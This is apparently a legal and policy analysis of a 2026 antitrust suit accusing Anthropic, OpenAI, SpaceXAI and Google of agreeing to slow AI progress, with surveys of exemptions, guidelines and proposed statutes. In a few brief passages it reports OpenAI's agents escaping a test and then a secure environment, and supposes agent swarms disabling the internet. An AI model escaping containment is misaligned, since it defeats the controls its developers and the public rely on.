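Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of everyone in the United States who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini.

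The complaint contains a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the rate at which their competing products improve, and that this restrains output and quality. They want a jury trial, three times their losses, and an order ending the agreement.

They object that the four companies took a "shortcut" by restraining themselves collectively when each should have answered for its own conduct. They do not dispute that AI is dangerous. They accept that any of the companies may slow down by itself for safety, and that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

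By early October, all four companies had received the complaint and none had answered it. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. The court scheduled the first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, for 23 December. The judge had not certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs sue on behalf of millions of people.

### Whether public support is an agreement

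Defendants in a case like this usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and considers whether they add up to a violation. For fifty years, a complaint survived if any conceivable set of facts could support it. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Twombly*, the 2007 telephone case. Plaintiffs must now allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable. Those facts must give the judge reason to expect that the companies' internal records will contain evidence of an agreement.

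The AI subscribers have a date, four executives and the executives' exact words, whereas the telephone subscribers could not name a time, place or person involved in the conspiracy they alleged. But the telephone companies had at least behaved alike for years, by staying out of each other's territories. The AI subscribers cannot yet point to any parallel behaviour, only to statements and meetings.

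*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) helps the plaintiffs. The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to stop supplying films to cinemas that charged too little or showed them in double features. Every letter named all eight recipients. No one proved that the distributors had discussed this with each other, but the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor went along with the plan knowing that the others had also been invited to join. Amodei's essay was likewise an invitation that the whole industry could read, and the companies could see each other's replies.

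But the court knew the distributors had accepted because they had changed their contracts. An invitation that nobody accepts does not violate Section 1. The FTC can act against such an invitation under its own statute, and did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, over remarks its chief executive had made on a public call with investors. Private plaintiffs can't use that statute, so the subscribers lose if the judge sees the essay as an offer that nobody had yet accepted.

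Each item of evidence has an innocent reading as well as a damaging one:

| Evidence | What the plaintiffs infer | What the companies could answer |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Each company knew that it would not slow down alone | The letter asked a government to act |
| Amodei's essay | He offered his rivals a limit on progress | He said the limit would need government support first |
| Altman's reply | OpenAI accepted | Altman shared an opinion and promised only to admit evaluators |
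| Musk's reply | SpaceXAI accepted | Three words of approval contain no promise |
| Lehane's confirmation | The companies were already coordinating in private | The talks may have been about testing or security |

Altman's reply is the most important of these. In ordinary English, agreeing *that* something should happen is different from agreeing *to* do it, and Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step, which doesn't limit how fast anyone may go. Anthropic had already adopted that step on its own and would presumably have kept to it even if everyone else had refused.

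The plaintiffs can reasonably respond that Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Companies that want to restrain one another need a way to detect cheating, as the light-bulb cartel did when it set up its laboratory, and it would be natural to build that first. But the same evaluators would also be useful to a company that had agreed to nothing. Banks have government supervisors working inside them, and people don't take this as a sign that the banks are fixing interest rates.

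Courts have disagreed about how much public statements prove. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss a suit alleging that four airlines had limited the number of seats they offered, partly by praising "capacity discipline" in public. Two of them later settled for a total of $60 million. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of a similar suit against the three main makers of memory chips. Buyers had alleged that the companies used public remarks to coordinate slower growth in supply, but the judges thought the remarks and the slower growth were just as consistent with each company watching the others and deciding for itself. The AI case is in California, where the memory-chip ruling is binding.

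But the memory-chip makers had described their own plans, while Amodei said what he thought the whole industry should do and explicitly called for coordination. Companies have ordinary business reasons to tell investors about their own production, but it is harder to find one for proposing that competitors limit their progress together. The best explanation is that Amodei believed what he wrote about the danger, and the plaintiffs don't deny that he did.

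The private talks may matter more than the essay. The plaintiffs allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July, and Lehane's remark confirms that three of the companies were in contact. Such contact can be harmless. Felstead proposed in 2025 that developers test models jointly, share safety information and pool resources, none of which requires anyone to limit their progress. The appeals court for the western states has held that attending trade meetings with competitors does not by itself suggest a conspiracy. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if the talks turned to release dates or the size of training runs.

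*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs can obtain such evidence only if the case survives a motion to dismiss. The allegations against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google seem detailed enough that a judge might let the case proceed, although the lack of any change in the companies' behaviour is a serious gap.

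The claim against SpaceXAI is much weaker. Lehane did not mention the company, and the evidence that it joined anything is essentially one post by Musk. But each member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the damages, and one that pays cannot make the others contribute. Even if SpaceXAI played only a small part in the alleged agreement, it could owe three times the losses of its own customers and of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini subscribers, which gives it a strong incentive to settle early.

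### Slowing down without an agreement

Suppose Anthropic announces that it will spend two extra months testing its next model. OpenAI had been rushing to release a competing model first, but now has more time and also spends two extra months on testing. Google sees this and takes longer too. Customers wait longer for all three models, as they would under a pact, even though the companies have promised each other nothing.

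This is conscious parallelism, which is lawful. The Supreme Court explained why in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). In a market with few sellers, each can see that its profits depend on what the others do, and a court can't sensibly order a company to ignore its competitors.

The case was about cigarettes. Liggett introduced cheap generic cigarettes in 1980, and by 1984 they were taking sales from the expensive brands. Brown & Williamson responded with its own generics and started a price war. Liggett alleged that its rival was selling below cost to make Liggett raise its prices. Brown & Williamson had only about 12 percent of the cigarette market, so it could recover its losses only if the other tobacco companies also kept prices high afterwards, without an agreement to do so. The court thought this was possible in theory but that Liggett had not proved it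 was likely.

The justices considered silent coordination difficult even in a concentrated industry. It works best when the market is stable, products are similar, and companies have only a few things to watch, such as a list price. Companies can easily misread each other's signals, and one company's misstep can restart competition.

Frontier AI has almost none of those features. Models differ in what they do well, new ones appear every few months, and a rival can't see how large a training run is or how much of a delay is due to testing. *Brooke Group* can therefore help either side. If all four companies slowed down at the same time, the plaintiffs could argue that this was very unlikely unless the companies had talked. The companies could reply that an exchange of friendly posts is a very poor way to hold back such an industry, so it is implausible that the posts affected what subscribers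 receive.

The companies can also argue that each had its own reasons to slow down. A developer whose agents escape from a test may be sued, lose customers or attract regulators. OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and on 26 September Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time because they had again escaped from a secure environment. A judge who thinks that each company would have slowed down anyway has little reason to infer an agreement. The July letter makes this defence harder, though, because its signatories had written that competition kept companies from slowing down alone. If that was true, each company's own reasons would not explain why they all slowed down.

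### The request for a waiver as evidence

The plaintiffs rely heavily on Amodei's request for a waiver. According to Stan, their complaint treats the events of 12 to 15 September as evidence that the companies knew the risk. Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver, which the plaintiffs take to mean he understood that they would be coordination among competitors. No agency had issued a waiver and Congress had passed no exemption when Altman said that OpenAI would not wait and Lehane confirmed that talks were already under way.

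A jury might find the sequence persuasive, but it is less useful for proving an agreement. A person who says that a plan needs permission, and asks for it, is normally describing something he has not yet done. Anthropic can argue that its chief executive separated the step the company could take alone from the step that needed the government, and that the company took only the first.

Altman's remark is more damaging, but its full wording is narrower than the plaintiffs' version. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, then said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He may have meant confidence that AI systems are safe, which OpenAI could provide by giving evaluators access. He did not say that OpenAI would begin limiting its progress jointly with its rivals.

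The companies' right to lobby together gives them some protection, but the Supreme Court has allowed judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. So the plaintiffs could probably show the jury Amodei's request for a waiver, but they could not win damages for the request itself.

If courts treated such requests as confessions, companies would stop making them. A developer unsure whether a safety project was legal would be better off keeping quiet about it, and the public and the authorities would know less. A judge therefore has reason to give the request little weight. But if the companies went ahead without an answer, this reasoning does not excuse them.

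A civil plaintiff under Section 1 does not have to prove that the defendants meant to break the law, so whether the companies knew they were taking a legal risk matters less than it may seem. If they agreed to limit output, an honest belief that this was legal would not protect them, and nervousness about antitrust law would not make them liable without an agreement.

### Whether slower improvement is an injury

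The price of a chatbot subscription did not rise, so the four subscribers allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge" rather than the price increase that antitrust plaintiffs usually complain about. People pay for a subscription partly to get each improvement as it arrives, and the companies advertise it that way. If an agreement slows those improvements, subscribers get less for the same money.

The idea is sound, and a simple example shows how an economist might put a figure on it. A subscriber pays $20 a month. With full competition, next year's model would be worth 20 percent more to her than this year's, at the same price. Under the alleged agreement it is worth only 10 percent more. She is getting 1.1 units of quality for a price that should have bought 1.2, so a fair price would be

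$20 × 1.1 / 1.2 = $18.33

She overpays by $1.67 a month, or $20 over the year. If 10 million subscribers were in the same position, they would have lost $200 million and could claim $600 million.

This calculation assumes that competition would have improved the model by 20 percent, which nobody can observe. If the figure were 15 percent, the overcharge would fall to 87 cents a month. Progress in AI comes in jumps, and even the companies are often wrong about when the next one will arrive. Since 1931 the Supreme Court has let juries estimate the size of a loss from imperfect evidence, but only after the plaintiffs have proved that they lost something.

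The more serious difficulty, Levine notes, is that the plaintiffs concede the effect has not yet appeared in any product. They date the agreement to September 2026, and models take months to develop, so the models subscribers used that month resulted from earlier decisions. The plaintiffs argue that the agreement had already changed how each company decides what to invest in and when to release models. Even if that is true, nobody has yet received a worse model because of it.

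The claim for an order to stop the conduct is more likely to succeed than the claim for damages. The *Clayton Act*, a 1914 statute that lets private parties enforce the antitrust laws, allows a court to act against a threatened loss even if no loss has happened yet. Subscribers who can prove an agreement would not have to wait until the slowdown affected their chatbots.

Even later, the plaintiffs would have to separate the effect of an agreement from other causes of delay. They accept that each company may lawfully delay a model for its own safety reasons. If a model arrives three months late and the company would have spent two of those months on testing anyway, only the remaining month counts as an effect of the agreement.

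Customers also value different aspects of quality. A model that is better at mathematics may be worth less to an accountant than one that never deletes the wrong file. If the extra time in the example made the model more reliable, and she valued that at another 10 percent of this year's model, the overcharge would disappear. A student who uses a chatbot to check her spelling might lose nothing if frontier models improved more slowly, while a programmer could lose a lot. The companies would raise such differences when the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify a class, because class members must have enough in common for one trial to settle their claims.

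Another group of subscribers has already lost an antitrust claim alleging a similar injury. Their 2025 suit alleged that Microsoft's exclusive cloud contract with OpenAI had capped the output and quality of ChatGPT, according to ClassAction.org's *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. The comparison is limited because that contract was between a developer and its supplier, and the plaintiffs were not Microsoft's subscribers. The *Buist* plaintiffs bought from the companies they are suing and allege an agreement among direct competitors, a kind of agreement that courts treat more harshly.

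### Whether the per se rule would apply

Under the per se rule, the plaintiffs would not have to prove harm to the market as a whole, so each side would try to define the agreement to its advantage.

The plaintiffs describe an agreement to make AI progress slower than it would be under competition. Such an agreement would be an output restriction, although progress is an unusual measure of output, and the companies' good intentions would be irrelevant. Amodei made it easier to describe the agreement this way when he wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that no company would fall behind for being careful, but a cartel gives its members the same assurance, because each can produce less without losing customers to the others.

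The companies would describe the slowdown as a common safety standard. Amodei wanted limits on "unchecked" progress, and defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it. A developer that met the standard sooner could presumably move on sooner. Courts judge most standards under the rule of reason, but no American court has ruled on an agreement about how fast AI should improve. The nearest American precedent, the 1969 smog case over an alleged pact to delay a technology, ended in a settlement without a ruling on which test to use.

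The exact wording of Altman's comment of 14 September may matter a great deal. He said that progress should be slower than it "could be", whereas the plaintiffs allege an agreement that it should be slower than competition would make it. These differ because a company that tests its models at all progresses more slowly than it could, even in a fiercely competitive market.

Nobody has published any terms, so the public facts do not settle which description is right. An agreement not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power before 2028 would be close to a classic quota, while an agreement not to release any model until evaluators have examined it would look much more like a standard, though it too could delay products. A judge might therefore wait to choose a test until the plaintiffs had seen the companies' records.

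Under the rule of reason, the subscribers would have to define a market and show substantial harm to competition in it. The four defendants make most of the strongest models, which helps the subscribers' case. But Meta and the Chinese developers are not part of the alleged agreement, and if customers could easily switch to their models, the defendants would have less power to limit what the market offers.

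### Who should decide the pace

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" among the most powerful companies control its safety, so he is not defending fast AI. Critics such as Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, likewise hold that no company should set the pace. On this view, Amodei's sincerity matters little, because he and his rivals would be deciding how much risk everyone else must accept from a technology they profit from, and nobody outside the companies elected them or can remove them.

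This objection is strong against a private agreement with no public authority behind it. Amodei accepts part of it. He wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, asked governments to make the first step compulsory for other frontier developers, and acknowledged that parts of the second would need government support. His defenders could add that the companies already set the pace, since each decides every few months how large a model to train. An agreement would change how they make that choice, but they would make it either way.

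If the plaintiffs won, the public still would not decide how fast to develop AI. A judge could forbid the four companies to agree on limits, but could not order any of them to develop AI faster or decide what speed would be safe. Each company would go back to choosing its own speed under pressure from the others. Rowley and his clients think that competition makes companies answer for their own safety. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, competition discourages caution, because a team that takes more care is more likely to lose.

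The critics' argument therefore supports a public rule better than a ban on private agreements. Only a government could impose such a rule, and President Trump had dismissed the calls for regulation by the time the subscribers sued. The suit also gives every developer's lawyers a reason to keep its safety staff off calls with competitors, including calls about tests and security incidents that the plaintiffs say they don't want to stop.

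## Waivers, exemptions and laws proposed in 2026

A developer's lawyers can let its safety staff join some calls with competitors. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that frontier developers already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The lawful routes range from published guidelines, which don't bind courts, to an act of Congress. Most would protect companies that test models together, but few would protect companies that agree to slow down.

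No official can simply suspend the Sherman Act, so "waiver" is a misleading word for any of these routes. In the 1930s major oil companies bought surplus petrol to keep prices up, with the knowledge of federal officials, and later argued that the government had approved. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that any tacit approval made no difference, because Congress had laid down a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not used it. If a White House adviser told four AI developers to go ahead and coordinate, they would be in much the same position.

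### New guidelines from the agencies

On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether they should replace the guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024, and they took comments until 24 April. Felstead reports that several commenters asked for protection for joint work on AI safety.

In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) asked the agencies to announce that they would not ordinarily challenge four kinds of AI collaboration: early research, the building of data centres and power supplies, technical and safety standards, and the sharing of information about privacy, security and moving data between services. Abbott was the FTC's general counsel from 2018 to 2021.

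Under Felstead's proposal, rivals could agree on how to test a model, how to classify incidents and what basic safeguards to expect. They could not make "naked" agreements on output, meaning ones that serve no larger productive project. A coordinated pause would therefore probably fall outside his safe harbour. He would also like the guidelines to describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule.

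The two agencies use guidelines to tell companies how they intend to use their discretion. Judges may find the guidelines persuasive, but judges, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all ignore them. The agencies can also withdraw them at any time. Antitrust experts were still asking for new guidance in mid-November.

### A letter about one plan

Companies with a specific plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. The department answers with a business review letter. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both deal with proposed conduct, so developers would have to ask before acting.

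In July 2020 the Justice Department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories and supplies for making COVID-19 antibody treatments. The companies had agreed not to exchange prices. During the pandemic the department promised to answer requests like theirs within seven days of receiving the facts it needed, while an ordinary request can take months.

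A favourable letter makes a criminal case very unlikely if the companies have disclosed everything. The department can still change its mind and bring a civil suit, and the letter does not stop states or customers from suing. That may be enough reassurance for joint testing, since few plaintiffs would sue over it anyway.

A pause is a harder request because officials would have to write that they did not object to competitors producing less. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, gave no sign in April that they would. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to make sure that companies did not break the rules on sharing information and collaborating. Asking is also risky because the department normally publishes requests and its replies, so customers' lawyers could quote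 an unfavourable one.

### The research act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against private plaintiffs, which a letter can't provide. If companies notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a joint research contract, the Act reduces triple damages to the actual loss under both state and federal antitrust laws. A defendant can also recover its legal costs from a plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim.

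The act does not protect a pause on releases, and it would give little protection to a pause on training, because it excludes most promises to stay out of other research. A promise not to train a larger model is one of these.

Felstead suggests that Congress amend the act to cover output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review, and it could start only after a specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous new capability. Courts would then judge the restrictions under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. But developers would still have to show a benefit to competition, and the Supreme Court held in the engineers' case in 1978 that safety is not one. For the amendment to work, Congress would also have to tell judges to count the reduction in risk.

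A standards organisation could do some of the same work, and the act also limits the damages it can owe. That limit does not cover the rival companies that vote on its standards, which could still owe triple damages if they used the standard to hold back competitors or one another.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve agreements between competitors. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, a term the act defines to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials then work out an agreement with the companies. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

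In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure for an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate deliveries of masks and gowns during the pandemic. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against federal antitrust claims and similar state claims, whoever brings them. They have to prove that they kept to its terms, and they lose the defence if they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

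This procedure is probably the strongest protection for safety talks available without a new law. It might even cover a slowdown. An administration could argue that a swarm of AI agents able to disable the internet threatens critical infrastructure, and that developers need time to prevent it. But governments have generally used the procedure to increase the supply of things such as masks or cargo ships. An agreement to produce less would be new, and a judge might doubt that Congress intended to allow it. The procedure also depends on a president who wants to use it.

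### Asking the government together

Developers don't need permission to lobby together. In the 1950s a group of railroads ran a publicity campaign against long-distance truckers, partly through organisations that only looked independent, to win laws that would hurt the truckers' business. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that this did not violate the Sherman Act, even though the railroads wanted to damage their competitors. The Court confirmed the rule in a 1965 case involving coal companies and a miners' union, and lawyers call it the Noerr-Pennington doctrine after the two cases.

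The doctrine clearly protects the July letter on pacing. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed it, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Neither customers nor state attorneys general could win damages for the letter's request, unless it was a sham that the companies used only to harass a competitor.

The protection does not cover developers who carry out the slowdown themselves. The Washington defence lawyers who stopped taking cases in 1983 argued that their boycott was a petition to the city for better pay. The Supreme Court rejected this because the lawyers were restraining trade to obtain a law, whereas the railroads had sought a law that would restrain trade. So four developers may ask Congress for a halt, but they may not halt together until Congress agrees to it.

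### Exemption by statute

Congress can exempt any conduct from the antitrust laws. For AI, it could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets competitors share signs of a cyber threat and defences against it without violating those laws. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 act would already cover OpenAI if it discovered how its agents escaped from a test and warned Google, but he would prefer an explicit exemption for AI.

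The 2015 act does not permit companies to exchange information about future competitive planning, which includes release dates and training schedules. An AI law modelled on it would therefore protect talks about safety but not an agreement to pause. Congress also gave the 2015 act an expiry date, and let it lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before extending it.

A 2006 law on pandemics was closer to what Amodei seems to have meant by a waiver for safety conversations. It let competing drug companies discuss vaccines and treatments at meetings that a federal health official called and chaired. The antitrust authorities could attend, and any resulting agreement needed the attorney general's approval.

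Senators sought an antitrust exemption for AI before Amodei asked for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. Congress passes this bill every year, so it attracts unrelated proposals. The exemption appears to have run into trouble in later negotiations, and it had not become law by September.

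### The reaction in Washington

Amodei's essay made an exemption much harder to pass quietly. Three days after he published it, two senior Republican senators rejected the idea at a hearing, according to a Politico report reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of warning of disaster to lock in a monopoly. If they were about to destroy the world, he said, "How about, stop." Josh Hawley said he would never agree to let three or four such powerful companies "collude together".

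The same day, Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at once. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, so he isn't hostile to all collaboration between competitors.

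His argument is weaker against Anthropic's proposals, which include size thresholds, than against a licence that only rich companies can afford. But Congress might not keep those thresholds, and companies that had won an exemption would have little reason to insist on them.

David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, said that companies are already free to slow down. The law does allow this if each company decides alone, but his argument doesn't address their fear of falling behind. It is a fairer reply to a developer that blames antitrust law for preventing delays it could have chosen on its own.

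In October the administration's language became harsher. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Amodei had publicly asked only for a narrow waiver for certain conversations. If the companies privately asked for more, officials had more reason to be suspicious than his essay gave them.

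Critics outside government shared some of this suspicion but still wanted the companies to talk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and instead propose a structure for safety talks that could be used until Washington provides real leadership.

In autumn 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill but disagreed over how far it should go. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered it the bill most likely to lead to action that year. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. At the end of September, President Trump met AI executives at the White House. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White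 House* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

### What antitrust experts advised

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts whether the law should treat agreements between competing AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation, or whether such agreements need special protection. It published their answers in November in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common answer was that companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. The Chamber did not name the experts it quoted or say how many held each view.

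Several of the experts recommended business review letters, and one added that the replies would have to be prompt. The same expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to write a clumsy exemption, but wished for more confidence that "today's antitrust agencies would perform better". At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

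The experts who thought existing law was adequate were mostly describing cooperation that leaves each company free to compete. One of the others noted that officials who approved a slowdown because safety matters more than competition would be weighing competition against another social goal, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. That expert still wanted guidance, because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But guidance can't override a Supreme Court decision. If Congress took the majority's advice, developers could test models together with some confidence, but an agreed pause would remain about as risky as before.

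### Why obeying a law is not a conspiracy

A statute that orders developers to slow down would also solve the problem, because Section 1 forbids agreements, and companies that obey the same order have not made one. Similarly, taxi drivers who all slow down when a city lowers the speed limit have not conspired.

The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to rents in 1986. Landlords in Berkeley, California, argued that the city's rent controls amounted to price fixing. The court disagreed, because the city had imposed the limits on its own and the landlords were obeying them. In 1980 it had struck down a California scheme under which wine producers set the prices that dealers had to charge. The state enforced those prices but neither chose nor reviewed them, so private companies were still setting them.

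A law on AI should therefore set the pace itself or have a public official set it. If Congress left the length of a pause to a committee of developers, they would again be deciding what their rivals could sell. Congress could authorise that, but it would have to say so clearly, and the law would then exempt the developers from competition law as well as order a pause.

Obeying an order also protects companies only for what the order requires. Suppose the law requires a 60-day wait and two developers agree to wait 90 days. Customers could sue over the extra 30 days, because the developers chose to add them by agreement.

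Some advocates of a slowdown think the government could act without a new statute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the government could already make American companies pace their work "with essentially no further preparation". A reader replied that no existing law allows this, and that agencies can act only under statutes Congress has passed. The reader has the better legal argument about training. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order stopped the release of two Anthropic models, but it relied on export powers, which do not obviously extend to training inside the United States.

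### The five principles in Amodei's November essay

On 30 November Amodei returned to the subject. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He still wants to slow it down, and he now puts more weight on law than on talks between companies. He proposes that a federal statute contain at least five elements:

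1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of the models they release commercially, as California already requires to some extent.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Anthropic had set out a version of this in June, in its proposal for aviation-style regulation.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Developers would have to admit evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed in September. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei says that a White House accord on "super intelligence" advocates similar steps for the whole industry.
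4. **A speed limit on AI that improves AI.** Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would also govern how fast the most capable models advance.

Developers could probably adopt the first three elements through common standards without much antitrust risk. An agreement on either of the last two would limit how fast competitors improve their products, so a statute makes the most legal difference for those two.

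Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters, says that Amodei wants the legal wait to be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has set itself a wait of 14 days. The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If a wait lasts W days and the new model makes research s times as fast, then the next model arrives later by

W × (1 − 1/s)

days. Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. A 90-day wait then delays its successor by 30 days, a 60-day wait by 20 days, and a 14-day wait by about 5. If a later model makes research four times as fast, the 90-day wait costs about 68 days. The limit would therefore slow developers only slightly while AI was a modest help to them, and much more if AI began to do most of the research. The calculation assumes that a developer would otherwise use its new model for research from the first day, and that inspectors could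 tell if it cheated.

The wait resembles a safety rule more than a market restriction because it responds to a particular hazard and does not limit how many companies may compete. Still, it would set back the leader more than a developer some way behind, because the trailing developer's new models speed up its research less. Amodei has a commercial reason to want a statute that imposes the wait on his rivals too, but anyone who had adopted a burdensome precaution alone would have the same reason.

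Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this passage and agrees. The essay also insists that a developer that obeys the law should remain liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. That liability would not undo the antitrust protection, because a Section 1 claim requires an agreement, while a victim of a cyberattack can sue a developer for carelessness even if the developer had no agreement with its rivals.

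By 2 December the essay had not led to a statute. Mowshowitz mainly objects that Amodei relies on careful management to make the risk very small, when even Anthropic's best practices may be woefully inadequate. If he is right, a law built on the five principles would be valid and enforceable but too weak.

### The case for a narrow exemption

The best argument for an exemption is that it can stop private lawsuits without requiring Congress to decide how fast AI should advance. Congress could pass a short exemption for talks long before it agreed on how long a pause should last. Companies also learn of new dangers first, and an exemption would let them respond without waiting for a regulator to write a rule.

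Other industries' experience with exemptions is a reason for caution. In 2007, a bipartisan commission that Congress had set up to review the antitrust laws recommended that Congress grant exemptions rarely. Companies that have an exemption fight to keep it, as Stigler's account of regulation would predict. For example, PYMNTS's *US: 'Commonsense' antitrust bill introduced* describes a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar and David Vitter to end the railroads' exemptions, which the senators blamed for high costs to farmers and coal-burning power companies. The railroads replied that they needed the exemptions to survive, and similar bills had already failed.

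An exemption can also fail to achieve its purpose. In 1970 Congress allowed competing newspapers in the same city to merge their business operations and set advertising rates together, so that both could survive. Many of the weaker papers still closed, after advertisers had spent years paying rates set without competition.

Those laws let companies coordinate prices or business operations, so they are stronger evidence against an exemption for a pause than against one for safety talks. The 2015 cybersecurity act is a closer model for talks, and it has not become known for protecting cartels. But the narrower the exemption, the less the companies need it. They can already discuss test methods with fairly little legal risk, and the serious risk comes from agreeing on output.

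Supporters and sceptics would attach different conditions to an exemption. Felstead wants the research act to include a time limit and a review, which would also suit a narrow exemption. Abbott's safeguards for information sharing would suit one too. They include independent administrators and "clean rooms", where a neutral party combines the companies' data without showing any of them the others' secrets. Ferguson's objection suggests that Congress should also avoid combining an exemption with rules that keep newcomers out. Hawley would apparently reject any exemption.

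An exemption for a pause would need stricter terms. A public official, not the companies, would have to decide when the danger justified a pause and when it was over. The exemption should expire unless Congress renewed it, and the companies should not be able to raise prices or keep out a competitor that met the same safety standard. Writing these terms would be much of the work of writing a mandate. Unlike an exemption, a mandate would also bind a developer that preferred to keep going.

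### The routes compared

| Route | Who grants it | Protection against private plaintiffs and states | Could it cover safety talks? | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | None, though a judge may find them persuasive | Yes | Unlikely, and customers could still sue |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | Justice Department or FTC, for one plan | None | Yes | In theory, but neither agency has shown any interest |
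| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Already law; companies notify both agencies | Rule of reason, and no triple damages | Yes, for joint research and testing | No, unless Congress amends it |
| Defense Production Act agreement | President, with a finding by the attorney general | A defence against both, which companies must prove | Yes | Perhaps, but nobody has tried |
| Joint lobbying | Nobody; companies may simply do it | Strong, but only for the request | Only talks about what to request | No, though companies may ask for one |
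| Statutory exemption | Congress | As much as Congress chooses | Yes | Only if Congress includes it |
| Statute ordering a slowdown | Congress | Strong, because obeying it involves no agreement | Only if the statute provides for them | Yes, as far as the order goes |

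## How much delay has been achieved so far

By early December 2026, Congress had not ordered a slowdown, and no group of developers had announced joint limits. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their own work, usually for a few weeks at a time, while other research continued.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI's first pause mainly affected reinforcement learning.

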